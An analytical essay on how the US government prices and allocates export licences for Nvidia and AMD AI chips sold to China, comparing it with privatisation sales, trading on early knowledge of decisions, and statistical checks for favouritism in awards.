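When Nvidia sells a scarce chip at its list price, the customer who gets it gains at the expense of Nvidia's shareholders. A government that charges less for a licence than it is worth instead transfers money from the public to the company its officials choose.

Suppose lobbying raises a company's chance of getting the $500 million licence for 50,000 chips from 20% to 40%. The lobbying is worth $100 million if the licence is free, but only $10 million if the office charges $9,000 a chip.

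The lower the price of a licence, the more a company gains from whatever helps it to be chosen. Under first come, first served, an early tip helps, as in India, where officials allocated licences in 2008 at a 2001 fee. Extra entries help in a lottery, and access to officials or a bribe helps under case-by-case approval. A well-run auction leaves little to lobby for, because the winner already pays about what the next bidder would have paid. But if the auction is badly run, a bidder can still gain a great deal by getting a rival excluded or seeing the other offers.

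### Fees, shares, duties and bids

A government can charge for a licence in four main ways.

- A flat fee is a fixed sum per chip. Everyone knows it in advance, but it goes out of date unless officials revise it.
- A share of revenue rises and falls with the sale price, so the government bears part of the risk. The seller can avoid some of it by cutting the price of the chip and charging more for servers, software or support.
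- A tariff, or import duty, works only if the goods enter the country. Customs officers can collect it at the border, but they charge it on the import value, which may be lower than the final sale price.
- A bid price comes from the applicants themselves, in an auction.

Only a price set by bidding changes with the value of the licence. Suppose a company can sell a chip to a Chinese buyer for $27,000. If the chip would otherwise bring in $10,800, the licence is worth the other $16,200, or 60% of the sale price. A 25% charge takes $6,750 of that and leaves the company $9,450, or 35% of the sale price. But if another customer would pay $24,300 for the same chip, the licence is worth only $2,700, or 10%. After the charge, the company would make $4,050 less by selling to China, so it sells to the other customer and the government collects nothing.

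The table compares the four charges in both cases, assuming a flat fee of $4,000, an import value of $20,000, and a next-best bidder who offers $14,000 for the valuable licence and $2,000 for the other.

| Charge per chip | Licence worth $16,200: government gets | Licence worth $16,200: holder keeps | Licence worth $2,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $4,000 | $12,200 | No sale |
| 25% of revenue | $6,750 | $9,450 | No sale |
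| 25% import duty | $5,000 | $11,200 | No sale |
| Bid price | $14,000 | $2,200 | Government gets $2,000, holder keeps $700 |

Both cases can arise with the same model of chip. An H200 left in a warehouse since American customers moved on has few other uses, so a licence to sell it to China is worth a lot. A new H200 uses memory that could have gone into a B200, so a licence to sell it may be worth very little. A fixed percentage therefore takes too little of the rent on old stock and may stop sales of new chips altogether. Stopping those sales might be good policy when American buyers are waiting, but a cap would do so more reliably.

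### The 15% and 25% charges

The United States began charging for chip sales to China in August 2025. In April, the administration had stopped exports of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, but it later reversed the decision. Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. Nvidia had expected to sell about $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in late April, and would have owed $1.1 billion on those sales, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

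The arrangement had little written basis. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not mention the payment. Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under these licences, 15% of which is $9 million.

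Trump announced the 25% charge on 8 December 2025, when he said he would allow sales of the H200. Huang had discussed export controls with him five days earlier, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). Cameron's *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (2026) uses the transcript of Huang's interview with House committees on 1 December 2026 to describe how Trump and Huang settled on the figure. Trump asked for 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump decided on 25%, which Huang accepted. Huang called the opportunity to sell in China "a big gift for us".

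Cameron reports that BIS approved sales of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese firms. At $27,000 each, every percentage point of the charge was worth about $157 million, and the difference between 50% and 25% was worth $3.9 billion. The $3.9 billion overstates what Nvidia gained from the negotiation, because 50% may only have been an opening position and might have stopped most of the sales. Nvidia also shipped far fewer chips than BIS approved. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales for the quarter to October, and 25% of that would be at most about $600 million.

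The president and the head of the company that would pay settled the rate between them. Nobody has published a valuation of the licences to support 15%, 25% or 50%. Charging a percentage also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales, which can conflict with deciding whether a buyer is safe. If all 580,000 chips had shipped, the Treasury could have received $3.9 billion.

### Why the government collects an import duty

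The US government faces two legal obstacles to simply charging for an export licence. The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state. The Export Control Reform Act provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence.

The August deal seemed to conflict with both. In CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, William Reinsch, who ran American export controls in the 1990s, suggested that the deal might survive the constitutional objection because many of the chips are made in and shipped from Taiwan, so they are not exported from any American state. The ban on fees has no such exception. Reinsch thought the legal question mattered less than the message that companies could buy the regulation they wanted, which he called "pay to play".

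For the H200, the administration moved collection of the 25% to the point of import. A White House official said in December 2025 that the government would collect it as an import tax when chips arrived from Taiwan for a security review, according to Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. The January licensing rule requires the chips to be tested in an American laboratory, so they must enter the country, and they incur a 25% duty when they do, as Covington (2026) explains. Trump proclaimed the duty on 14 January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules out this refund, known as drawback.

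The duty covers almost nothing else. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, consumer products, industry and public bodies, and lets the commerce secretary exempt other uses. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* lists the two narrow technical bands to which the duty applies. One covers chips with a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200. The other includes the MI325X.

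Narrow bands usually give companies a reason to design around them. Reinsch recalls that when the United States put tariffs on Japanese motorcycles above 700 cubic centimetres in 1983, 695cc models appeared within months. The licensing rule prevents this because it covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it.

Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that collecting the charge as an import duty doesn't make it lawful. An exporter can't use the licence without paying the duty, so she regards it as a licence fee. She also doubts that Section 232 applies. The proclamation is based on America's dependence on foreign chips, yet the duty exempts nearly every chip that Americans will use and falls on chips about to be exported.

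The government has a reasonable defence of its use of Section 232. In 1976 the Supreme Court allowed President Ford to use it to charge licence fees on imported oil, and courts have generally been reluctant to second-guess presidents on national security. But those fees were meant to reduce oil imports, whereas the H200s enter the country only because BIS requires it.

The new route may have weakened the government's position under the Export Clause, because the H200s leave from an American state, whereas the H20s never entered the country. The Supreme Court allows a charge on exporters if it pays for a government service, as the Cato Institute noted when discussing the August deal. In 1998, however, the Court struck down a harbour tax on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo rather than on use of the harbour. A 25% duty on 50,000 chips with an import value of $20,000 each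 is $250 million, which can't plausibly be the cost of reviewing one application.

Dong lists many parties that could sue, including rival chip makers, cloud companies, American customers who wait longer for chips, and states that lose corporate tax. The exporters have the least reason to sue because they would rather pay 25% than lose the market. Huang told the House committees that Nvidia would "of course comply" with the same charge on its more advanced Blackwell chips. Many of the other potential plaintiffs buy from Nvidia or need export licences themselves.

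If a court cancelled the charge but left the licences in place, the licences would become free and the exporters would keep the whole rent. Better-designed charges would face the same two legal obstacles. BIS could not auction export licences or charge a flat fee unless Congress lifted the ban on fees, and even then the Export Clause might prevent it for chips that leave from American soil.

### First-day gains when governments sell companies

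Governments have rarely sold export licences for chips, so there is little direct evidence on how much officials misprice them. But they have sold hundreds of state companies on stock markets, where anyone can compare the government's price with the closing price on the first day of trading.

The largest early comparison, *Share Issue Privatizations as Financial Means to Political and Economic Ends* (1999) by Steven Jones, William Megginson, Robert Nash and Jeffry Netter, covers 630 share sales by 59 countries between 1977 and 1997. When a government sold shares in a company for the first time, the price rose by an average of 34.1% on the first day. At that average, a government that received $100 million had sold shares worth $134 million. The median gain was 12.4%, so a minority of very cheap sales pulled up the average.

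When a government sold more shares in an already listed company, the average gain was 9.4% and the median 3.3%. Officials could look up the market price in these later sales, so uncertainty about value probably explains part of the larger gain in first sales. The first buyer of a new kind of export licence faces the same uncertainty, and a second round of licences should be easier to price.

Private owners also sell shares too cheaply. Since 1980, shares in American companies have risen by just under 20% on average on their first day of trading, according to the standard records, kept by the economist Jay Ritter. These owners have no wish to give money away, so a first-day gain on its own is poor evidence of favouritism. It is more useful to ask who received the cheap shares and why.

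### Royal Mail

In October 2013 the British government sold 60% of Royal Mail, the national postal company, at 330 pence a share, and raised £1.98 billion. The shares closed the first day at 455 pence, up 38%, which gave the buyers a gain of £750 million. When the National Audit Office, the government's auditor, examined the sale in *The Privatisation of Royal Mail* (2014), the shares stood 72% above the sale price.

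The department responsible had reasons to be cautious. Postal workers were voting on a strike, earlier attempts at privatisation had failed, and its advisers warned that some large investors might drop out at a higher price. But institutions had asked for more than 20 times as many shares as they were offered. The auditor concluded that the department had put too much weight on completing the sale and could have got better value for taxpayers.

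The allocation is harder to defend than the price. The department gave larger allocations to 16 "priority investors" because it expected them to be stable, long-term shareholders. They sold almost half of these shares within a few weeks, which the terms of the sale allowed. Postal workers, who received a tenth of the company free, had to keep their shares for at least three years.

The government did not name the priority investors until the end of April 2014, after pressure from Parliament. One was an asset-management arm of Lazard, the bank that had advised the government on the sale. The arm reportedly made about £8 million by selling its shares soon after the sale. Lazard said that the two businesses operated independently, and nobody has shown that the arm had inside information, but a government can avoid such suspicion by barring its adviser's whole group from buying.

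Estimates of the loss differ widely. A later review led by Lord Myners, a former City minister, judged that the government might have raised about £180 million more, a quarter of the first-day gain. A seller usually has to offer some discount, and the first-day price of 455 pence depended on eager buyers trading a few million shares. The government could not have counted on selling 600 million at that price. Late in 2018, after a profit warning, the shares fell below 330 pence.

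### Loans for shares

Russia's loans-for-shares auctions of late 1995 are the standard example of a giveaway to insiders. The government was short of cash, so it borrowed from banks and gave them shares in state companies as security. If it did not repay by September 1996, the lender could sell the shares and keep 30% of any profit. The government set aside no money for repayment, so the loans were in effect sales.

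Twelve auctions decided who would lend, and in the most notorious ones the organiser was connected to the winner. Oneximbank ran the auction for 38% of Norilsk Nickel, a giant metals producer, and won with an offer of $170.1 million against a reserve price of $170 million. A rival had offered $355 million, but the organisers rejected that bid because it exceeded the capital of the bank that guaranteed it. Another bank, Menatep, handled bids for 45% of the oil company Yukos, and a company linked to Menatep won with an offer of $159 million, $9 million above the reserve.

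In *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Treisman disputes most of the usual account, in which the government created the oligarchs by handing Russia's best companies to a few bankers for a fraction of their value. He argues that the loans-for-shares scheme covered only a small part of Russian industry, that the prices were in line with international practice, and that the scheme explains little of the later rise in inequality. The biggest beneficiaries were Soviet-era managers, who kept control of companies such as Lukoil and Surgutneftegaz. The firms that the bankers took over went on to do much better than comparable state companies.

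Treisman argues persuasively against judging the 1995 prices by what the shares were worth in 2005. In 1995 the Communists were leading in the polls and might have taken the companies back, so nobody would have paid the later value. The companies' good management after the sale is weaker support for the scheme, because an honest auction might have found equally good owners and raised more money.

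His argument also doesn't account for the rejected Norilsk bid. A rival offered twice as much on the same day, under the same political risks. The rival's weak guarantee was a fair concern, but a neutral organiser could have asked for a cash deposit or a second guarantor. So the auctions may have been unfair even if the prices were normal for Russia at the time. Similarly, a modest estimate of the loss from a chip allocation wouldn't show that officials ran it fairly.

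### Innocent discounts and favours

A government can have three honest reasons for setting a low price. One is to reduce the risk that the sale will fail, since a failure that delays the whole programme costs more than a small discount. Officials also have a personal reason to avoid a failed sale, because it makes headlines at once, while the loss from selling too cheaply is spread over millions of taxpayers.

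Another reason for a discount is that some buyers know less than others, as the economist Kevin Rock explained in *Why New Issues Are Underpriced* (1986). Suppose a lot is equally likely to be worth $120 or $80, and experts can tell which. At $100, the experts bid only for the good lots, so an ordinary buyer gets half of the good lots it asks for and all of the bad ones. On average, it gets two bad lots for every good one and loses a total of $20 on the three. It breaks even only if the price falls to about $93. A university or small firm bidding for computing time against a large cloud company is in much the same position.

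The third reason is a wish for wide ownership, or in the case of chips, for small laboratories to get some as well.

Each reason implies something an outsider can check about who should get the cheap asset. If the aim was wide ownership, many small buyers should have received it. If the discount was meant for long-term holders, they should still hold the asset a year later, a test the Royal Mail allocation failed. If the seller offered a discount because it feared the sale would fail, the discount should shrink when many buyers apply. When the stated reason doesn't match who received the asset, favouritism becomes a more likely explanation, though incompetence remains possible.

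An independent valuation provides a starting point for the price. The valuer should have no links to the applicants and earn the same fee whether or not the sale goes ahead. The valuer should finish before the office knows who has applied, so that nobody can adjust the value to suit a favoured company. Officials may choose a lower price, but they should record the discount and the reason for it.

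The office should publish its allocation criteria at the same time, in terms an auditor can test. One such criterion is "companies that will use the chips in their own data centre for at least two years". "Long-term investors" is too vague, because any buyer can claim to be one.

A holding period makes such a promise binding. Export licences already restrict resale of the chips, but the holding period should also cover changes in the ownership of the licence holder, except in bankruptcy or with the office's consent. Swan and Unitech, for example, brought in foreign partners by transferring or issuing shares in the companies that held their Indian licences.

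A clawback returns part of an unexpectedly large gain to the government. Suppose the office charges $2,000 a chip and also takes 80% of any profit above $4,000 a chip. A company that makes $10,000 a chip after the fee pays another $4,800 and keeps $5,200. One that makes $3,000 pays nothing more, so the sale still goes ahead, whereas a flat 25% charge might have stopped it. But companies will try to hide their profits, so the office has to be able to inspect their accounts.

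The terms need to be in the licence from the start. In 1997 Britain imposed a windfall tax on utilities that it had privatised too cheaply. The government took nine times a company's average annual profit in the first four years after the sale, subtracted the sale price, and taxed the difference at 23%. A company sold for £1 billion that then earned £200 million a year would have owed £184 million. The tax raised about £5.2 billion, but many of the original buyers had already sold their shares at a profit, so people who had paid the full market price bore much of the tax.

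## Announcing decisions without giving anyone a head start

A fair price for licences reduces what a company gains from being chosen for one, but people can still profit from hearing about a decision before everyone else. Applicants who know in advance can file early or stockpile, and anyone who knows can trade shares before the news moves share prices, even without applying for a licence.

Nvidia's shares rose more than 4% on 14 May 2026, when Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Bought Nvidia Stock*. Someone who had bought $1 million of stock the day before would have made about $40,000. The approvals probably weren't the only cause. The rise added roughly $220 billion to Nvidia's value, but Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee put the approved sales at no more than $26 billion. President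 Trump was meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing that day, and investors may have hoped more would come of the meeting.

### Who knew what about the H200

| Date | Event | Who knew more than the public |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | Huang discusses export controls with Trump | Both men and their aides |
| 8 December | Trump announces H200 sales and the 25% charge | Until the announcement, the same small group |
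| 19 December | Nvidia applies to supply Tencent | Nvidia and BIS |
| 13 January 2026 | BIS announces the detailed rule, in force from 15 January | Until the announcement, the officials who drafted it and anyone they consulted |
| By 11 May | BIS has approved 879,868 chips | BIS, other departments and the exporters |
| 14 May | Reuters reports about ten approved buyers | The same people, who also knew the quantities |
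| 19 November | A House committee publishes the records | Few people, as far as these approvals go |

Private knowledge was worth most to a share trader before 8 December, because that day's announcement settled whether Nvidia could hope to sell the chip in China. Even Commerce staff reportedly learned of the decision from the press. After the announcement, insiders could have advance knowledge only of the details, such as the cap at half of American sales.

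Those details still mattered to applicants. Nvidia applied to export chips to Tencent more than three weeks before BIS announced the rule. Because the exporter makes the application, Nvidia could also decide which Chinese customers to apply for first. By May, BIS had approved about as many chips as IFP thought the cap allowed, so applying early may have been an advantage.

The approvals were not officially announced, so officials and companies knew about them for days or weeks while shareholders did not. On a fixed date each month, BIS could publish the total number of chips approved without revealing any company's secrets.

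### Rules that arrive without warning

American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and then wait at least 30 days after publishing the final version before it takes effect. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from all three steps. The Bureau of Industry and Security used this exemption for the H200 rule, which took effect on 15 January, the day it appeared in the Federal Register.

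The main argument for surprise is that buyers stockpile when they get notice. Suppose Chinese buyers take 50,000 chips a month, and officials give 60 days' notice of a ban. If the buyers triple their orders, they get 300,000 chips before the ban instead of 100,000. A shortage limits this, since factories can't triple their output in two months. But a seller with a large stock, as Nvidia reportedly had in late 2025, could fill the orders at once.

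This argument works only for rules that tighten controls, and the January rule loosened them. Chinese companies could not legally stockpile H200s while BIS was still refusing to license them, and BIS did not cite stockpiling as a reason for skipping notice. BIS could have published the full terms in December and accepted the first applications a month later, at little risk to security. Nvidia would have lost some time, but every applicant would have started with the same information.

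When officials need to tighten a rule quickly, they can put it into force first and take comments afterwards. BIS issued the AI Diffusion rule as an "interim final rule" in January 2025, with a 120-day comment period (Fortune, 2025). Most of its requirements were not due to apply until May, which left time to stockpile, but an office could use the same procedure to freeze exports from the first day.

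A private warning to one company is worse than either public notice or complete secrecy. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that the White House had supposedly paused plans to restrict Nvidia's H20 after Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago. On 15 April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it six days earlier that H20 exports would need a licence. Its shares fell about 7% the next day. For those six days, people at Nvidia and in the government had information that would have let shareholders avoid the loss by selling early.

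### The president's Nvidia trades

Trump's financial disclosures show that his accounts traded Nvidia shares around the time of several decisions about chips. The disclosures give the date of each trade and a broad range for its value, but not the profit or loss. The table combines trades reported by IBTimes UK, India TV's *Trump knew of Nvidia spying row a year ago* and a letter to Trump published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

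| Date | Trade in Nvidia shares | Nearby decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Bought $1 million–$5 million | A day before the administration revoked the AI Diffusion rule |
| 23 July 2025 | Bought $1 million–$5 million | Same day as the AI Action Plan |
| 9 December 2025 | Traded $5 million–$25 million | A day after the H200 announcement |
| 6 January 2026 | Bought $500,000–$1 million | A week before BIS announced the H200 rule |
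| 10 February 2026 | Bought $1 million–$5 million | Same day as news of 41,000 more Nvidia chips for Armenia |

Financial Express calls the December trade a purchase, while India TV calls it only a transaction. Either way, the trade came after the news, so it did not rely on advance knowledge of the announcement.

The January purchase is weaker evidence than its date suggests, because investors had known for four weeks that Trump would allow H200 sales. The May purchase is harder to judge because neither newspaper gives its exact date. The Commerce Department said publicly on 7 May 2025 that it would replace the Diffusion rule, and BIS formally announced this on 13 May. If the accounts bought on 12 May, the plan was already public, but if the analysis dates the revocation to 7 May, they bought before the news.

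The letter, from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Robert Garcia, lists 30 examples of suspicious timing, but the examples aren't independent of one another. On 10 February, the accounts bought Nvidia, Axon, Boeing, GE Aerospace, Motorola Solutions and Dell, and sold Meta. The letter connects these trades to seven different events, from a contract for Tasers to a speech in Georgia. One large portfolio reshuffle seems a likelier explanation than seven tips on the same day.

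*Trump Bought Hundreds of Stocks the Day Before He Paused Tariffs* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the accounts made 327 purchases worth up to $12.8 million on 8 April 2025, including Nvidia shares. Trump paused the tariffs the next day, and the S&P 500 rose nearly 10%. If the purchases rose with the index, they gained as much as $1.2 million in a day.

Trump denies any part in the trades and has said that he never speaks to the people who run his money. According to Financial Express, White House spokesman Davis Ingle said in October 2026 that independent managers make every investment decision and copy recognised indexes such as the Schwab 1000. Ingle added, "There are no conflicts of interest."

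Moneywise objects that a Schwab 1000 fund would appear in the filing as one line, not thousands of trades. But an investor can also copy an index by owning each company's shares separately, which is called direct indexing. Software then sells shares that have fallen, to reduce the investor's tax bill, and buys others to stay close to the index. Nvidia makes up roughly 7% of the big American indexes, so a manager investing $10 million of new money this way would buy about $700,000 of its shares.

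Much of the trading fits this explanation. *Trump's 3,711 trades point to multiple stock-market strategies* (Lee, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) found that many trades in the first quarter of 2026 fell on days when index providers changed their lists. The accounts also sold heavily on days when the market dropped. In *Trump's 927-page disclosure is just a normal Tuesday* (Gioino, 2026), the founder of Frec, a direct-indexing firm, says that a typical account makes 500 to 2,500 trades a quarter and that more than 3,000 would not surprise him. His firm sells the service, so he has a reason to make so much trading sound normal.

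It doesn't fit all the trades. The filing marks 625 of the 3,711 as "unsolicited", which means the broker did not initiate them. Lee and colleagues describe them as mostly purchases that look more ad hoc than the rest. The label doesn't prove that Trump chose the shares, because orders sent to a broker by an independent adviser might also receive it. Nearly all of the unsolicited trades took place in March, so the label probably doesn't apply to the Nvidia purchases in January and February.

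Bruce Sacerdote, a Dartmouth economist, told Lee and colleagues that he had found no strong evidence that the accounts beat the market, even around policy changes. That is mildly reassuring, but a few well-timed trades could easily go undetected among thousands of ordinary ones.

### Comparing the trades with chance

DeKleptocracy, an anti-corruption group, counted trades around policy decisions in 2025 and found about 2,100 in 68 companies linked to AI, including 1,143 in chip, cloud and AI model companies. It reported that 367 trades took place within seven days of important decisions, 159 of them within three days.

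Someone who trades all year will often trade near a decision by accident. Suppose the government makes 12 important decisions in a year, each with a seven-day window around it. If the windows don't overlap, they cover 84 of the year's 365 days, or 23%. Someone who traded at random would make about 23% of their trades inside the windows, so only a clearly higher share would need explaining.

To apply this test to the 367 trades, we need to know how many trades DeKleptocracy started from and how many decisions it used. India TV and Financial Express don't make clear whether the 367 come from the 1,143 trades or the 2,100, so the share could be either 32% or 17%. India TV names seven decisions but doesn't say whether there were others. It also isn't clear whether the windows cover the days before a decision, the days after, or both.

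| Decisions and windows | Days covered | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| The seven named, week up to each decision | 42 | 12% |
| The seven named, a week either side | 84 | 23% |
| 12 decisions, week up to each decision | 84 | 23% |
| 12 decisions, a week either side | 180 | 49% |

(The rows for the seven named decisions allow for two that fell on the same day and another nine days later.)

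So the true share could be almost three times what chance would produce, or about a third of it. The published counts aren't enough to show whether anyone's timing was suspicious.

Another comparison avoids both unknowns. If the accounts had traded on tips about imminent decisions, their trades would probably bunch up close to the decisions. Of the 367 trades within seven days of a decision, 159 (43%) were within three days. An even spread would put 43% there if the windows cover one side of the decision, or about 47% if they cover both, so the counts show no bunching. This check is rough because it gives a $5,000 trade the same weight as a $5 million one and can't detect somebody who acted a week early.

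A better analysis would choose which decisions to study before anyone looked at the trades. It would count only trades made before a decision and in the profitable direction, such as purchases before good news. Trades after a decision are to be expected, since policy announcements often cause market swings that trigger automated trades.

It should also count a busy trading day as one event. The accounts made 95 trades in AI companies on the day before the Diffusion rule's revocation, but if software placed them all in one rebalancing, they count as one coincidence. American Companies' *Trump Financial Disclosure Reveals 21,000 Trades Made In 2025* reports that ten days accounted for about a quarter of the year's trades. If one or two of those days fell inside a window, the result could change completely.

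The managers' order records would be much better evidence than any of these counts, because they should show when each order began and whether a computer model, an adviser or someone else started it. Warren and Garcia asked Trump for such details in August.

### Releasing the news to everyone at once

An office can prevent many of these suspicions by publishing its decisions on dates announced in advance. Every applicant then knows when to be ready, and if the office publishes outside trading hours, investors have time to read the news before they trade.

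Saturday morning in Washington is a good time to announce a decision because the American and Asian stock markets are closed until at least Sunday evening. During the week, American shares trade before and after the main session, and shares in TSMC and SK hynix trade in Asia during the American night.

A calendar can also mean that officials have to keep a decision secret for longer, such as four weeks if they decide on the 2nd and publish on the 30th. They should therefore make the final decision as close to the release as possible. They also need an exception for emergencies, and should have to give a written reason each time they use it. Otherwise they will use it for decisions that are merely awkward.

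The channel used for an announcement can also give some traders a head start. Trump often announces policy on Truth Social, whose parent company began selling a faster feed of its posts to trading firms in August 2026. Geo News' *Truth Social to sell fastest access to Trump's posts for traders* (2026) reports that the feed covers ten influential accounts and that Trump's trust owns about 41% of the company. The feed costs up to $100,000 a month, according to NPR's *For sale* (2026).

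Trump's official posts become public for everyone at the same moment, but trading firms pay his company for faster delivery (Novaknown, *Trump’s Company Sells Fast Traders a Head Start on His Official Posts*, 2026). A few milliseconds are enough for a computer to trade first. Renée Jones, a former official at the Securities and Exchange Commission, told NPR that the service appears to break insider-trading law. Robert Frenchman, a defence lawyer quoted by Geo News, thinks a platform may lawfully give some customers faster access. San Francisco has sued the company, which says critics have invented a theory of insider trading based on public information.

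An export office can act before the courts settle this by publishing on its own website on a Saturday, when the stock market is closed and a lead of a few milliseconds is worth nothing to someone trading those shares.

### Logs, trading bans and blind trusts

Before the release, officials should log everyone who learns of a decision, with the date and time, including people outside the government such as company executives whom officials consult. European Union law requires listed companies to keep similar lists of people with inside information. If a suspicious trade appears later, investigators can compare the names with the trader's contacts. Such a log would have helped after the leak of the Powder River coal figures, and in India it could have shown who knew that Raja had moved the cut-off date.

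A log will miss any phone call that nobody writes down, and junior staff may hesitate to record what a president told a friend over dinner.

Disclosure of officials' own trades is the main safeguard in current American law. Senior executive officials, including the president, must report trades worth more than $1,000 within 45 days, but the late fee is only $200, according to Shaw. That is too little to deter someone trading millions of dollars of shares. The public learned of Trump's April 2025 purchases more than a year later. JURIST's *Trump disclosure reveals repeated lapses under ethics laws* (2026) adds that every trade on his form for early 2026 is flagged as reported late.

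The STOCK Act of 2012 bars officials from trading on privileged information, but it lets them own and trade shares. To prove a violation, prosecutors would need to show that an official knew the information and used it, which is difficult when an outside manager places the orders. A separate conflict-of-interest law bars most executive officials from working on matters in which they have a financial stake, but the president is exempt. IBTimes UK found no formal investigation or charges over the Nvidia trades when it reported on them.

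Members of Congress face the same conflict. NOTUS reports that Representative Gil Cisneros bought $15,000 to $50,000 of Nvidia shares one November, while the company was lobbying Congress over sales to China. He said outside advisers handle his day-to-day trading.

A trading ban would be simpler to enforce than the current law, because nobody would have to prove what an official knew, but it wouldn't stop an official from tipping off a friend. The Stochastic Parrot's *Trump or his managers made nearly 28,700 trades* (2026), from an automated news-analysis site, describes a House ban that covers members, their spouses and dependants. That list leaves out the president and the officials who write export rules. A Senate committee approved a broader bill in July 2025 that would also cover presidents, though only from the next term.

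It also matters whether officials can keep the shares they already own. The White House says that managers copy an index, which is a defence against the charge of insider trading but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. If Trump knows that he owns Nvidia shares, he knows that a generous export rule could make him richer, no matter who chose the shares.

In a true blind trust, an independent trustee replaces the original investments and doesn't tell the owner what the new ones are. Trump has called his arrangement "a blind account", but he signs disclosures that list the trades by company. A broad index fund would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because $100 million in one would include about $7 million of Nvidia. Officials who decide on chip exports could instead hold government bonds or a fund that excludes chip makers and their largest customers.

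## Checking awards for favouritism

A well-timed share trade may show that somebody heard about a decision early, but it is little help in judging whether the decision was fair. For that, an auditor has to look at who got the licences. Favouritism is hard to detect this way because companies with good connections often have good applications too. A large company, for example, can afford both a former official on its staff and a well-guarded data centre.

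### Comparing similar applicants

Suppose 200 companies apply for export licences and 100 of them have political connections. Officials approve 60 of the connected companies and 40 of the others. If connections made no difference, chance would produce a gap of 20 percentage points or more about once in 200 times.

But the connected companies may also be larger or safer. To allow for this, the auditor compares companies of similar size and risk:

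| Applicants | Connected, approved | Others, approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, low risk | 32 of 40 (80%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 10 points |
| Small, low risk | 18 of 30 (60%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 10 points |
| Large, high risk | 8 of 20 (40%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 10 points |
| Small, high risk | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 10 points |
| All | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 points |

Half of the gap arose because 70 of the connected companies were low risk, compared with only 50 of the others. The other half may be due to favouritism or luck. If connections don't matter, the chance of a result this uneven is about 13%, according to the Mantel-Haenszel test, a standard test for grouped data. With 800 applications and the same percentages, the chance would be about 0.25%.

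Matching applications by risk rating can also hide favouritism. If officials rate their friends' applications as less risky than they are, an auditor who relies on those ratings will compare the friends' weak applications with strangers' strong ones. Somebody who doesn't know the applicants' names should therefore re-rate a sample.

BIS had approved only 21 H200 applications by 11 May 2026, too few for this kind of test, so an auditor would learn more by reading the files. Comparing awards with requests is still useful. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the approved chips went to companies designated as Chinese military firms, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). But the four companies he meant had also asked for about a third of all the chips requested, so the totals don't suggest that BIS favoured them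 over other Chinese buyers. The totals also don't show whether BIS had checked the buyers properly, which was his real question.

### Donations and tariff exemptions

Tariff exemptions provide far more data. In 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative began imposing new tariffs on Chinese goods and let importers apply for exemptions. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies. Officials approved 14.6% of these applications. The researchers compared the decisions with each company's lobbying and political donations in the 2016 election cycle, before the companies could have known about the tariffs.

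Companies were more likely to get an exemption if they had given more to Republicans, who held the presidency, and less likely if they had given more to Democrats. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differ) in Republican donations raised the chance of approval by 3.9 percentage points, while the same increase in Democratic donations lowered it by 3.4 points. For lobbying, the chance rose by about 2.2 points. Fotak and colleagues estimate that political spending added 94 approvals overall, out of 1,022.

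The penalty for Democratic donors is the most telling sign of favouritism. Lobbyists can help a company honestly by giving officials useful facts, but a donation to the other party doesn't make the company's application less informative.

Fotak and colleagues also tested several innocent explanations. They left out companies from strongly Republican states, compared companies within the same state and industry, and allowed for the number of jobs at each company. The effect of donations held in every test, but the effect of lobbying was no longer statistically significant once they compared companies within a state.

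The study's result for goods covered by "Made in China 2025", a Chinese industrial plan, looks wrong. Officials had said they would be less willing to exempt these goods. The study estimates that coverage by the plan cut the chance of approval by 67 percentage points, and it states that officials almost never approved such goods. But the averages it reports imply that officials approved nearly a quarter of those applications and only 9% of the rest. The statement and the averages can't both be right, so the study may have misclassified some products. The donation results don't depend on this, since they also appear in a version of the analysis that ignores the plan.

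The study can't show that a donation won any particular exemption. Each exemption covered every importer of the same product, so a favour to one company also helped rivals that imported it. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Fotak and his co-authors note that their findings cover only one administration.

Fotak and colleagues also examined 14,671 requests to the Commerce Department for exclusions from separate tariffs on steel and aluminium. The department approved about 89% of them, and donations made no difference. The researchers attribute this to the department's more open process and its inspector general, an internal watchdog.

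### The inspector general's warnings

The inspector general was much less impressed with that process. Importers could ask to be excluded from the metal tariffs, and American producers could object. The International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, advised BIS on contested requests, and BIS made the final decision.

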